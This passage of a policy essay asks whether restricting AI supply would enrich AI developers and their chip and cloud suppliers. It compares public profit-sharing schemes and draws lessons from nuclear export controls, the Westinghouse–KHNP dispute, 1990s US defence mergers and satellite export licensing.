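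Annualized revenue deserves the most caution, because a company calculates it by scaling up revenue from a recent period to a full year. Dir.bg's Bulgarian report *OpenAI губи над 10 млрд. долара за тримесечие въпреки рекордните приходи* puts OpenAI's figure at about $50 billion in October, some $20 billion less than investors had heard a month before. A quarter with $10 billion of revenue implies only $40 billion a year.

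Both developers might earn large profits later. For now, they pay most of their customer revenue to the companies that supply their computing power, and OpenAI pays those companies more than it receives from customers. Neither developer's current losses show what it would earn if supply were restricted, because both spend heavily to stay ahead of rivals that restrictions might remove.

### What investors gain before there are profits

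A share's price reflects the profits investors expect, so a company's owners can become rich years before it earns those profits. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November 2026 at a value of about $2 trillion. Its seven founders together own about 10%, worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026).

Chip and cloud companies also own part of Anthropic. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought shares in a $26 billion private sale that accompanied the listing. Amazon holds $6.2 billion of Anthropic's debt that can convert into shares, according to TheWrap's *Anthropic Reveals $80.7 Billion Loss, $16.3 Billion in Revenue in IPO Filing*. If developers ever earned higher margins at their suppliers' expense, the suppliers would recover a little of the money as shareholders.

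Anthropic has also promised to buy computing power worth roughly $800 billion, according to an October estimate in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's reading of the listing documents. The Korea Times put the commitments at nearly $900 billion in November. If Anthropic can pay, the suppliers would collect that money long before ordinary shareholders saw much profit.

If governments announced a regime that investors expected to raise Anthropic's profits, the share price would rise that day. Existing shareholders would collect the gain, and later buyers would pay for it in the price. The economist Gordon Tullock described this problem in *The Transitional Gains Trap* (1975), using taxi permits as an example. Someone who bought a permit at the full price earned only an ordinary return, but would lose heavily if the city abolished the limit on permits. In the same way,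 if an AI restriction lasted ten years, pension funds and small savers who had bought the shares later would have a strong reason to defend it, though they had never profited from its introduction.

Some foreigners would gain as part-owners of the companies. The National reports that the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX took part in Anthropic's $65 billion funding round earlier in 2026. That helps wealthy investors in a country with a large state fund, but it does not help a hospital in Kenya that pays more for the AI model it uses.

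### Five ways to share the money

Governments and companies have proposed several ways to give the public some of the profit. Most of them define the public as Americans.

| Arrangement | Size | Who is paid | Anyone abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US share of chip sales to China | 15%, then 25% of the sales covered | US Treasury | No |
| US stake in Intel | Cost $8.9 billion, later worth about $41 billion | US Treasury | No |
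| OpenAI's reported offer | 5%, worth $42.6 billion in July 2026 | US government, possibly American households | No |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5%, worth about $100 billion at listing | Whoever Anthropic chooses | Possibly, but with no promise |
| Windfall Clause | Nothing until profits become enormous | Humanity broadly | Yes |

### A cut of chip sales to China

In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold to China. In December, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell a better chip, the H200, if the government received 25%. Companies have long collected royalties on foreign sales, as the reactor maker Westinghouse did from companies abroad that built its designs. It is more unusual for a government to charge its own exporters, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and a 2018 law forbids fees for export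 licences. In January 2026 the government instead put a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips, which applies to chips that pass through the United States on their way to China.

Buyers can pay part of the charge. In the three-seller example, a company that keeps only 75% of the price acts as though each unit cost 26.7 instead of 20, and the price rises from 40 to 45. The government collects 619, the companies' profit falls from 1,200 to 756, and buyers lose 288. If all those buyers were Chinese, they would contribute to the US budget without any say over how the government spent it.

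This arrangement also gives the government a financial reason to allow sales that its own security officials may think dangerous, because it receives a quarter of the revenue from permitted sales and nothing under an export ban.

### Intel and the government as shareholder

In August 2025 the US government bought 9.9% of Intel, an American company that designs and manufactures chips, for $8.9 billion. Mint reports that the stake's value peaked at $61 billion, then fell sharply to about $41 billion. The government promised to vote its shares mostly as Intel's board recommends, so the stake brings it money more than control, though it will not realize the gain until it sells. It has announced 43 deals involving shares, or rights to buy them, since the start of Trump's second term.

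A government that owns shares in these companies gains directly from higher margins. Suppose it owns 10% of the three companies in the example and must decide whether to license a fourth. The price would fall from 40 to 36, and the three companies' combined profit would fall from 1,200 to 768. The government would lose 43 as a shareholder. Home buyers would gain 99, so a government that cared equally about its shares and its citizens would still issue the licence. With a 25% stake, it would lose 108 and might refuse. Foreign buyers would gain 149 from the fourth company, but this calculation excludes their gain.

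Governments already gain from high margins through tax. The US federal government takes 21% of taxable company profits, far more than a 5% stake would pay. But tax revenue doesn't depend much on which American company earns the profit. If a customer left Intel for another American manufacturer, the Treasury could collect as much tax as before, while the government's Intel shares would lose value. Owning shares therefore gives a government a reason to favour particular companies when it sets tariffs, awards contracts or grants licences.

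Government stakes in AI companies may also make it harder to let one fail. Gertz and Kilcrease worry that a monopolist at any stage of AI production could become too big to fail, weakening the government's power to protect national security. A government that owned part of that company would lose both money and a supplier by disciplining it.

### OpenAI's reported offer

OpenAI suggested giving the US government 5% of the company, according to unnamed Financial Times sources cited in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026). The July report described the talks as early and said that the plan might need an act of Congress and might also extend to other AI developers. OpenAI had first raised the idea with the White House more than a year earlier.

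The gains from US government stakes in AI companies would go to Americans. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a proposal to use the returns for a dividend to American households. It resembles a "Public Wealth Fund" that OpenAI suggested in an April policy paper. Senator Sanders's plan for a 50% stake would benefit the same people.

In the example, a 5% public stake in the three companies would pay 60, about a fifth of the 291 that home buyers lose through restriction. A 50% stake would pay 600, about twice that loss. Foreign buyers would receive nothing in either case, although they lose 50% more than home buyers. A large enough public stake can therefore make restriction popular at home without making it fairer to foreign buyers.

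A 5% gift would also be cheap for OpenAI if it helped to secure a licence. In the example, the three companies gain 568 from restriction and would give away 60. Nobody has shown that OpenAI expects anything in return, but the gap between those figures is a good reason to keep any such gift separate from licensing decisions.

### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

In October, Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced a fund that would receive 5% of the company's shares if stockholders approved. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. Possible uses include large donations to charities and direct payments to "specific populations", such as workers whose jobs AI disrupts.

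Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* notes that Anthropic has not disclosed the baseline for the extra shares, how it will count the increases, or who will qualify for money. A doubling in value could bring the fund's stake to 9% if each step is half the baseline, because it would count as two steps, or to 7% if each step is half of the previous level, because it would count as one. The board could also decide to add nothing.

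Anthropic would wholly own the fund, a limited liability company. The fund would be more open than the American government's schemes because people abroad could receive money from it, but they would have no right to that money and nobody to complain to if it went elsewhere. Recipients would also have no say in how Anthropic is run. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure in which the founders have 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and a trust of outside experts can choose most of the directors.

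The fund would also gain value as Anthropic's margins rose. A charity in Lagos that relied on the fund's grants would have some reason to support a regime that made AI more expensive for the rest of Nigeria. Elon Musk responded to Anthropic's announcement by promising one share of SpaceX to "every kid in America". Those shares would be worth about $10.7 billion in total, and none would go to children in other countries.

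### The Windfall Clause

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford proposed a broader scheme in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). An AI company would legally bind itself in advance to give away a large part of any extraordinary profits for the benefit of humanity. It would owe nothing until its profits passed a very high level, such as 1% of the world's yearly output, which is now more than $1 trillion.

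The plan's timing is clever because a company that thinks such profits unlikely gives up little by signing today and gains goodwill with governments and employees. Once the profits arrived, its shareholders would strongly oppose the same promise. Of the five plans, only this one is designed to include foreigners, though the company or a body it sets up would still have to decide who gets what.

However, the threshold is so high that a company could collect a great deal of rent without reaching it. If Nvidia repeated its latest quarterly profit for a full year, it would earn about $261 billion, roughly a quarter of the threshold. Goldstein and Salib's hypothetical 2045 company, with a profit of $100 billion, would also owe nothing. A clause aimed at profits from restricted supply would need a much lower threshold, or one tied to the company's profit margin instead of its size. It would also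 have to cover chip and cloud companies, which now make most of the profit.

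## Whether nuclear export controls enriched the suppliers' companies

Governments have restricted sales of nuclear technology for half a century, so the nuclear trade is a good test of whether restriction brings companies the extra profit that critics of AI restriction expect. One American company used an export rule to win money and territory from a Korean competitor, but American companies as a group lost most of their foreign market during the years of strict controls.

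### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The following year, seven governments, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began negotiating common rules for nuclear exports. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which now has 48 members. It decides by consensus, and each government applies its guidelines voluntarily.

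The guidelines, published in 1978, call for particular restraint in selling plants that enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, because such plants can make material for bombs as well as for power stations. In 1992 the group tightened the rules by allowing countries without recognised nuclear weapons to buy reactors only if they accept international inspection of all their nuclear sites, known as full-scope safeguards.

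Critics call the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) a cartel. *The Future of the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Hibbs, 2011) records concerns that the group is "an exclusive club" that undercuts other states' rights to nuclear commerce. Members of an ordinary cartel agree to sell less so that they can charge more. The NSG sets no prices and doesn't limit how many reactors its members sell, so any extra profit would have to come indirectly.

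### Gheorghe's theory of the nuclear market

The political scientist Eliza Gheorghe also calls the group a cartel, but approvingly. In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019), she argues that competition between exporters helps countries get the bomb. The market she describes has buyers, suppliers, and great powers that act as "thwarters" by limiting what suppliers may sell.

When many suppliers compete, a buyer can play them off against each other to get lower prices, better equipment and looser conditions. A supplier that insists on strict inspections may lose the order to one that doesn't.

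A working cartel stops this by making every supplier insist on the same conditions. Gheorghe expects great powers to manage this most easily when there are few of them and they are on good terms. Her dates fit this expectation. Seven of the ten states that have built nuclear weapons did so by 1974, two more by 1990, and only North Korea has since.

Gheorghe treats countries rather than companies as suppliers and doesn't measure profits, but her theory has implications for company profits. Companies lose sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants, which the cartel largely forbids. They still compete for reactor orders, so buyers can bargain over the price, but a rival can no longer force them to include a cheap enrichment plant to win the order. Countries without enrichment plants have to keep buying enriched fuel from abroad, which gives fuel companies a lasting source of income.

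The theory also suggests that great powers' companies may sell most when the cartel fails. If the great powers can't agree on limits, Gheorghe expects them to export as widely as they can to influence how buyers use the technology, and their companies profit from the government's promotion of exports.

The nuclear regime is a loose guide to AI. Nuclear controls withhold the most dangerous equipment but let most countries buy reactors. An AI regime that allowed exports of finished services but not model weights would resemble the nuclear one, while a regime that denied whole countries the best models would shrink the suppliers' market much more.

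### Westinghouse and its Korean competitor

The clearest case of an export rule raising one company's profit comes from American law rather than the NSG. South Korea learned to build modern reactors from an American company, Combustion Engineering, whose reactor design Westinghouse acquired in 2000. Two state-controlled Korean companies, Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO) and its subsidiary Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power (KHNP), developed their own reactor, the APR1400, from that design. In 2009 a group led by KEPCO won a $20 billion contract to build four of them in the United Arab Emirates, and KHNP was soon competing with Westinghouse in Europe.

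The Part 810 regulations control transfers of American nuclear technology. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Part 810 Conference* explains that ordinary reactor technology may go to listed countries under a general authorisation, while transfers to other countries need case-by-case approval. *When Export Controls Meet IP* (Cooley and Andersen, 2026) adds that the rules cover foreign licensees who pass American technology on to a third country.

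In October 2022 Westinghouse sued the Korean companies in Washington. It asked the court to declare that their plans to share the APR1400 design with foreign customers fell under Part 810. The companies replied that they had developed the reactor independently, so American controls did not apply.

KHNP nevertheless tried to follow the rule by sending the Department of Energy information about its Czech bid in December 2022. The Czech Republic was on the list of generally authorised countries, so the rule required only a report. According to Asia Business Daily's *US Government Halts Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power's Czech Nuclear Plant Export*, the department rejected the filing in January 2023 because a report had to come from an American person or company. In practice KHNP needed Westinghouse to file the report. Westinghouse wanted the same contract, and by declining to file it could hold up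 a sale that the rule did not forbid.

Westinghouse lost its lawsuit in September 2023, when the federal district court held in *Westinghouse Electric Co. v. Korea Electric Power* that the company had no private right to enforce Part 810. Steptoe's *Private Rights of Action in Federal Statutes*, written by the law firm that represented the Korean defendants, explains that the Atomic Energy Act leaves enforcement to the Attorney General. Westinghouse appealed and continued a separate arbitration over its licence contract.

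KHNP's victory in court did not solve its filing problem. In July 2024 the Czech government chose it as preferred bidder for two reactors. Three weeks later, American officials told the Koreans that a Department of Energy laboratory had found Westinghouse technology in their design. Asia Business Daily's *What Happened on August 7, 2024* attributes this account to a confidential KHNP briefing to members of the Korean parliament. KHNP did not give lawmakers the documents they requested about the finding.

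The companies settled on 16 January 2025, and Westinghouse's appeal ended the following month. Westinghouse (2025) announced the settlement but kept its terms confidential. Most public information about them comes from Korean press reports and parliamentary hearings.

| Term | How well established |
|---|---|
| The two sides settled and agreed to end all legal actions | Westinghouse confirmed it |
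| The agreement says the Korean reactor used Westinghouse technology | KHNP's acting head confirmed it in parliament |
| KHNP cannot enter the European market on its own, except in the Czech Republic | KHNP's acting head confirmed it in parliament |
| KHNP needs a waiver to build its reactors in the United States | Cameco, which owns 49% of Westinghouse, confirmed it in 2026 |
| For each reactor exported, the Koreans buy $650 million of goods and services from Westinghouse and pay a $175 million fee | Reported |
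| The agreement lasts 50 years and then renews every five years unless both sides end it | Reported |
| Canada, Mexico, Japan and Ukraine are also closed to KHNP | Reported |
| A bank guarantees $400 million per reactor | Reported |

Asia Business Daily's *KHNP Admits Limits to Independent Exports* (2025) covers the confirmation from parliament. The reports also say that Westinghouse will supply all the fuel for Korean reactors in the Czech Republic and Saudi Arabia, and half the fuel for those elsewhere.

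The reported payments come to $825 million a reactor, about 9% of the Czech price. Of that, $650 million pays for equipment and services that Westinghouse has to provide at some cost. If it kept a fifth of the $650 million as profit, a figure chosen only for illustration, and all of the remaining $175 million, it would make about $305 million on every reactor its competitor exported. That profit would be rent, though part of it may also be a fair price for technology that Westinghouse owned.

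The closed markets may be worth more than the payments. Within seven months of the settlement, KHNP had withdrawn from Sweden, Slovenia, the Netherlands and Poland. Its president told parliament that it left Poland because a new government there had dropped the project. World Nuclear News' *KHNP pulls out of Dutch reactor project* quotes a Dutch minister as saying that KHNP cited strategic considerations unrelated to the project. But given the later admission by KHNP's acting head, the settlement is the most likely reason for at least some of the withdrawals.

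KHNP's exit left the Dutch government negotiating with Westinghouse and the French company EDF. In the Cournot example used earlier, going from three sellers to two raises the price from 40 to 46.7. A real reactor tender is too different from the example for that figure to be a forecast, but losing a bidder probably raises the price there too.

A non-binding plan that the American and South Korean governments outlined in autumn 2026 gives some idea of what the American market is worth. It covers eight reactors in the United States, up to two of them Korean. Westinghouse would grant a one-time waiver and receive about $2 billion for each Korean reactor in licence fees, services, subcontracts and fuel supply, according to World Nuclear News' *USA, South Korea targeting six AP1000 and two APR1400 units* (2026). That figure, which is Cameco's own estimate, is more than twice the reported payments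 on a reactor sold elsewhere.

It is hard to say how much of this Westinghouse owes to the export rule. It had a serious claim to the technology and might have won the arbitration. Earlier agreements, in 1997 and around the Emirates sale, had also given American companies fees and work. Westinghouse reportedly supplied about $2 billion of equipment for the four Emirates reactors, or $500 million each. But those agreements, unlike the later one, closed no markets and were not almost indefinite. The Czech deadline and the need for an American filing probably explain much of the difference.

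KHNP's president at the time, Whang Joo-ho, said that he could not call the terms fair but that the company could "endure and still profit", according to Central European Times. He offered his resignation in September 2025. Korean officials had reason to exaggerate the American pressure, because that pressure made the concessions look unavoidable.

The US government has also supported Westinghouse more directly. Korea JoongAng Daily's *What Korea stands to gain — and lose — from U.S.-Saudi nuclear deal* reports that the deputy energy secretary urged Korean officials in October 2025 to offer Saudi Arabia American reactors instead of their own. In July 2026 the United States signed a nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia that promised American companies more access to the Saudi programme. Saudi Arabia is one of the markets the settlement reportedly left open to the Koreans. If Westinghouse wins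 the order, the Koreans would have given up Europe without securing the Middle East. Korean builders and parts makers would probably still get work, because American companies can no longer build such plants alone.

Two Canadian companies, Brookfield and Cameco, own Westinghouse, so its profits don't go mainly to Americans. An American rule thus moved money from a Korean state company to Canadian shareholders, while the United States gained some jobs and influence. The AI chip rule's exemption for American buyers in Malaysia could have a similar effect if foreign investors own shares in the American cloud companies.

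### How the United States lost its enrichment customers

One company's success with Part 810 doesn't show that export controls made American suppliers in general richer. In the early 1970s the United States had a near monopoly on enriching uranium for reactors outside the Soviet bloc. The Atomic Energy Commission, a government agency, ran the plants, and companies such as Westinghouse and General Electric could sell reactors abroad partly because buyers trusted the United States to supply the fuel.

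In mid-1974 the commission stopped taking new orders because existing contracts had filled its plants' capacity. It also made some orders from foreign customers conditional. Brazil, which was already buying a reactor from Westinghouse, could no longer count on fuel for later ones. In 1975 it signed an agreement with West Germany for up to eight reactors, together with the enrichment and reprocessing technology that American companies could not offer.

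Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany had already founded Urenco to enrich uranium, and France had set up Eurodif with several partners. These governments acted partly because they didn't want to depend on Washington, and the closing of the order books confirmed their concern and brought the ventures customers. The United States lost much of its foreign enrichment business over the following years. The last large American-owned enrichment plant closed in 2013, and the only large one now running in the country belongs to Urenco.

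The commission had run out of capacity, so this was more a failure of supply than an export control. It is still relevant because foreign customers cared whether they could rely on American fuel, not why they couldn't. Graylin and Rosenwasser make the same argument about the order that cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models in June 2026. Customers would find it harder to leave if no one else could build a substitute. Urenco and Eurodif could build one because European governments had the money and the engineers, and nobody stopped them.

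The German agreement with Brazil also shows that a lost sale can be worth less than it seems. Brazil completed only one of the eight planned reactors, 25 years after the agreement, and the German enrichment technology never worked commercially.

### Reactor exports under strict controls

American companies won most reactor orders outside the Soviet bloc until the early 1970s, but very few after 1980. A 1978 US law required most foreign customers to accept full-scope safeguards, 14 years before the NSG adopted the same condition, so American exporters faced a stricter rule than their French and German competitors. This is the opposite of what one would expect if controls protected the home country's companies.

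But the controls were only one cause, and perhaps not the main one. Orders at home collapsed after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, and the skilled workers and specialised factories gradually disappeared. The two newest American reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, took seven years longer than planned and cost nearly two and a half times their original budget. Foreign buyers had good reason to hesitate regardless of the export rules. Westinghouse went bankrupt in 2017, largely because of losses on its American projects.

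Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, gained most of the export market that American companies lost. In 2024 it was building about 20 reactors abroad, more than all other exporters combined. Its main attraction is that the Russian state lends most of the construction money, and Rosatom can also supply the fuel and take it back after use. Price does not explain its lead. Figures published by Korea's industry ministry in 2024 put construction costs at $6,250 per kilowatt for Russian companies, $5,833 for American ones and $3,571 for Korean ones. The ministry has an interest in making Korean reactors look cheap, but even a large error would leave Russia without an obvious cost advantage.

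Russia belongs to the NSG, so Rosatom grew under the same rules as its competitors, though a determined government could bend those rules somewhat. *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Hibbs, 2017) describes how Russia sold India reactors without full-scope safeguards by claiming that a 1988 agreement exempted the sale. Washington asked for proof of a commercial contract from that time and never got it. China later made a similar claim for reactors it sold to Pakistan. A supplier state that reads the rules loosely can therefore win business from a stricter one, which fits Gheorghe's prediction that a cartel weakens as rivalry between great powers grows.

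### Who sold to India after 2008

India offers a good test of whether a supplier state can turn its influence over the rules into sales. India had never accepted full-scope safeguards, so after 1992 the NSG's members were not supposed to sell it reactors or fuel. The United States agreed in 2005 to negotiate nuclear trade with India, but it needed the group's permission. According to Hibbs, the United States first considered requesting an exception that depended on India meeting specific criteria. Instead the United States, France and Russia, which all wanted to sell to India, insisted on a unique exception with no conditions. The group granted it in September 2008, after the United States pressured several reluctant members.

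The three governments plainly hoped for sales, which makes this look like suppliers bending their own rule for commercial gain, but Washington also wanted India as a partner against China. The companies gained unevenly. Rosatom, which was already building two reactors at Kudankulam in southern India, signed contracts for four more. India chose sites for six Westinghouse reactors and six French ones but had not signed contracts to build any of them by the end of 2025. Uranium producers did better. Cameco, which did not yet own part of Westinghouse, agreed in 2015 to sell India several million pounds of uranium.

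The United States did most of the diplomatic work, but a Russian state company got the reactor contracts. One reason was India's new accident law, which exposed Western suppliers to claims they did not face in other countries.

### Who pays for an accident

Nuclear suppliers are largely shielded from liability for accidents, a protection that few other industries have. Under the Paris Convention of 1960, the Vienna Convention of 1963 and most national laws based on them, the company that operates a plant is liable for the damage from an accident, even if it did nothing wrong. Victims can claim only from the operator, up to a limit set by law, and normally only in the courts of the country where the accident happened. The operator can recover money from the reactor's supplier only if their contract says so or if an individual caused the damage on purpose.

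This arrangement helps victims because they don't have to prove who was at fault and the operator must carry insurance. But it lets a supplier sell a reactor abroad without paying for the risk that its design is defective. The suppliers of Japan's Fukushima reactors included General Electric, Toshiba and Hitachi. After the 2011 disaster, the operator, Tokyo Electric Power, paid more than ¥10 trillion in compensation with heavy government support. Several thousand people sued the three suppliers, but a Tokyo court dismissed their case in 2016 because Japanese law made only the operator liable.

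The protection is very valuable to suppliers, but export controls did not create it. It covers domestic sales as well as exports, and it would exist without the NSG. The protection and the controls can still reinforce each other, because a country that objects to the protection has fewer alternative suppliers when controls limit who may sell.

India did object. Thousands of people had died after gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal in 1984, and many Indians thought the American parent company had paid too little. In 2010 parliament passed a law that made the operator liable first, as the conventions require. But the law also let the operator claim its money back from a supplier whose defective equipment or poor service had caused the accident, even if their contract said nothing about such claims. Another section left open the possibility of victims suing suppliers under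 ordinary law.

American, French and some Indian suppliers objected strongly. The Indian government tried to reassure them in 2015 with an insurance pool and an official statement that the law did not allow victims to sue suppliers. Rosatom kept building, which suggests that a state-backed supplier can accept a risk that a private company won't. Westinghouse and EDF still had no contracts ten years later, though the high price of their reactors was also an obstacle.

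In December 2025 India replaced the law with one that also opened nuclear power to private companies. The new law dropped the operator's claim against a supplier for defective equipment, so an operator can now recover from a supplier only if their contract allows it or if someone caused the damage on purpose. It caps the operator's own liability at ₹30 billion (about $330 million) for the largest plants and at less for smaller ones. If a design fault in a future Westinghouse reactor in India caused an accident, people living nearby would have no claim against Westinghouse.

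## Whether arms mergers and export licences favoured the big contractors

American arms makers sell mainly to their own government, which encouraged them to merge in the 1990s and requires a licence for most weapons they export. The mergers weakened competition for contracts but did not clearly raise prices. The licence requirement helped foreign competitors in at least one industry, satellite manufacturing.

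### The 1993 dinner and the mergers

In 1993 the defence secretary, Les Aspin, invited the heads of the largest arms makers to dinner at the Pentagon. Norman Augustine, who ran Martin Marietta, recalls in WBUR's *The last supper* (2023) that he asked why they were there. Aspin told him that he would find out in 15 minutes and probably wouldn't like it.

According to *The Myths of the Last Supper* (Mullins, 2025), Aspin's deputy, William Perry, then showed the 20 to 25 executives a graph suggesting that the shrinking defence budget could not support all their companies. He said the Pentagon would not order mergers but would repay some of the cost of reorganising after a merger. Since reorganising meant firing people, the policy became known as "payoffs for layoffs".

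Between 1994 and 1997, Northrop bought Grumman, Lockheed merged with Martin Marietta, Boeing merged with McDonnell Douglas, and Raytheon bought the defence businesses of Hughes and Texas Instruments. The Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022) says that the number of aerospace and defence prime contractors, which sell whole weapon systems directly to the government, fell from 51 to 5.

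That count, from a 2002 commission, overstates the change because the 51 companies did not all compete with one another. The five largest contractors' share of defence contract spending rose from 21.7% in 1990 to 31.3% in 2000. The department's figures for individual weapons are more informative.

| Weapon | Sellers in 1990 | Sellers in 1998 | Sellers in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 | 3 |
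| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Surface ships | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Satellites | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Launch rockets | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Tracked combat vehicles | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Mullins doubts that the dinner caused the mergers. Companies were already leaving the industry in the 1980s, and in 1992 a Pentagon official had told executives that mergers were inevitable. She cites research showing that defence mergers followed the merger wave in the wider economy more closely than they followed defence spending. The government probably sped up the mergers rather than causing them, though she accepts that its encouragement may have helped some avoid antitrust challenges they deserved.

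### Why one buyer might want fewer sellers

An arms maker has to pay for its factories and engineers even when orders fall, and the Pentagon eventually covers those costs through its contracts. When arms makers merge, the Pentagon has fewer sets of overheads to cover but also fewer bidders to choose from.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the Air Force buys 100 aircraft a year. Each company's cost per aircraft is equally likely to fall anywhere between $80 million and $120 million. The cheapest company wins, at a price just below the next-cheapest company's cost. With n sellers, where n is at least two, the average price in millions of dollars is

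P = 80 + 40 × 2/(n + 1)

A sole seller charges $120 million. The government also pays $800 million a year in overheads for each company that stays in business.

| Sellers | Average price per aircraft | Cost of 100 aircraft | Overheads | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $96 million | $9.6 billion | $3.2 billion | $12.8 billion |
| 3 | $100 million | $10.0 billion | $2.4 billion | $12.4 billion |
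| 2 | $106.7 million | $10.7 billion | $1.6 billion | $12.3 billion |
| 1 | $120 million | $12.0 billion | $0.8 billion | $12.8 billion |

In this example the government does best with two sellers, so it gains from the first mergers and loses from the last one. With smaller overheads it would want more sellers. The example leaves out delays and poor work, which are harder to punish when the government has nobody else to hire.

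### What the mergers did to bidding and prices

The best evidence comes from Carril and Duggan (2020). *The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement* covers 4.3 million contract awards and changes from 1985 to 2001, across 97 product markets. Because markets can become concentrated for many reasons, Carril and Duggan isolated the increase in concentration that came from the four large mergers.

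Carril and Duggan measured concentration with an index that adds up the squares of the companies' market shares. If two companies with 10% each merge, their part of the index rises from 0.02 to 0.04. A merger therefore raises the index most where both companies were already large. Martin Marietta had about 21% of the market for guns and similar weapons and Lockheed had almost none, so their merger barely changed the index there. In guided missiles, where Lockheed had 22% and Martin Marietta 5%, the merger raised it by about 0.02. Carril and Duggan compared markets like these before and after the mergers.

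They found that a rise of 0.02 increased the share of money awarded without competition, or after a single bid, by about 7 percentage points, from an average of 42%. The same rise also moved about 5 percentage points of spending from fixed-price contracts to cost-plus ones, under which the government repays the contractor's costs and adds a fee. The companies faced fewer rivals and passed more of the risk of overruns to taxpayers.

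However, the researchers found no evidence that the mergers raised what the government paid. Total spending fell in the markets that the mergers affected most. In a separate comparison of 194 major weapons programmes, costs rose 1% to 2% more where the contractor had merged, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

These price results are weaker than the bidding results. The contract data don't show how many items the government bought, so lower spending could mean fewer purchases rather than lower prices. The margin of error on the programme comparison is wide enough to include a rise of about 10%. If the mergers also let competitors charge more, comparing merged with unmerged companies would miss it. Carril and Duggan also could not measure quality. Another study, *What does consolidation mean for performance?*, links higher concentration to more cancelled contracts.

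Their preferred explanation is the government's power as a buyer. The government provides about 70% of Lockheed Martin's revenue, so if the company overcharged on one contract, it could lose the next. Few customers of AI companies have that power. A hospital in Kenya or a bank in Brazil buys too little for its supplier to fear losing it, so the absence of a clear price rise in defence is poor evidence that foreign customers would be safe from price rises under AI restrictions.

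The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reported in 2019 that the Pentagon had also awarded 67% of 183 major weapons contracts without competition, and that five corporations had won 47% of the 183. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 of the costliest weapons programmes and finds that major ones now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a first usable capability.

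Market power does not explain all of this. GAO attributes much of the delay to unrealistic schedules and to starting programmes before the technology is ready, and both could happen with any number of contractors.

### Mergers that the government refused

In July 1997 Lockheed Martin announced that it would buy Northrop Grumman for $8.26 billion, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Industry Shrinks, Lockheed Grows*. The Justice Department went to court to stop the deal, and the companies gave up a year after announcing it. The Pentagon had urged arms makers to merge in 1993, but in 1998 it supported the effort to block this merger of two of the largest.

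Carril and Duggan used the failed merger of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman as a check on their method. If something other than mergers had been reducing competition in markets where large contractors overlapped, bidding should also have weakened where these two companies both sold, but it did not.

Lockheed Martin also failed to buy Aerojet Rocketdyne, which makes rocket motors for missiles. The Federal Trade Commission sued to block the $4.4 billion deal in January 2022, and Lockheed abandoned it the next month. Raytheon, a competitor in missiles, bought motors from Aerojet, so Lockheed could have raised Raytheon's costs or delayed its supplies.

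The two cases show that a government can still say no to companies it depends on. But the Pentagon reviewed only about 40 of some 400 defence deals a year, according to Mondaq's *DOD Contemplating Increased Scrutiny of Defense M&A Transactions*. It was also protecting itself as a customer, and foreign buyers of the same missiles benefited only because their interests happened to match the Pentagon's.

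### How arms export licences work

The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover everything on a list kept by the State Department, from missiles to technical drawings. An American company that makes a listed item must register and pay a yearly fee of at least $3,000, even if it never exports. It generally needs a licence or another approval to send a listed item abroad, or to show a controlled drawing to a foreign engineer, even in its own office. Congress can also object to the largest sales.

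The rules still apply after the sale. A foreign buyer needs American permission to resell the item, and a European company that puts a listed American part into its own product generally needs permission to export that product. This resembles the rule that Westinghouse used against its Korean competitor.

A company can easily afford the fee, but it also needs specialist staff, lawyers and secure computer systems. As with the AI rules, these fixed costs are hardest on small companies. If they came to $600,000 a year, a parts maker with sales of $5 million would spend 12% of its revenue on them. It may stop exporting, or sell its parts to a large contractor that already has the staff and deals with the foreign customer.

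### American satellite makers and ITAR

In 1996 the US government moved licensing of commercial communications satellites from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which treated them as ordinary goods with some military uses. Congress returned licensing to the State Department from March 1999 because it feared that two American manufacturers, Hughes and Loral, had helped China improve its rockets while investigating failed launches.

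Many accounts say that the change ruined a dominant industry. Satellite Today (2000) reported that from 1995 to 1999 American companies won 75% of orders for commercial geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator, but only 38% in the first seven months of 2000. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Satellite Industry Reeling Under New Export Controls* (2000) reported a fall from 75% to 45%, citing a trade association. The Space Review puts the average share before 1999 at 83%.

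These figures use different measures, and some come from people who were campaigning against the rules. Customers order only a few dozen such satellites a year, so a few orders can change the share a great deal. Issue Number One, a journalism site at the City University of New York, reports that companies lost $20.8 billion a year. That can't be right, because the world spent only $11.8 billion on satellites in 1998. Breaking Defense gives almost the same figure, $21 billion, for the entire decade to 2009.

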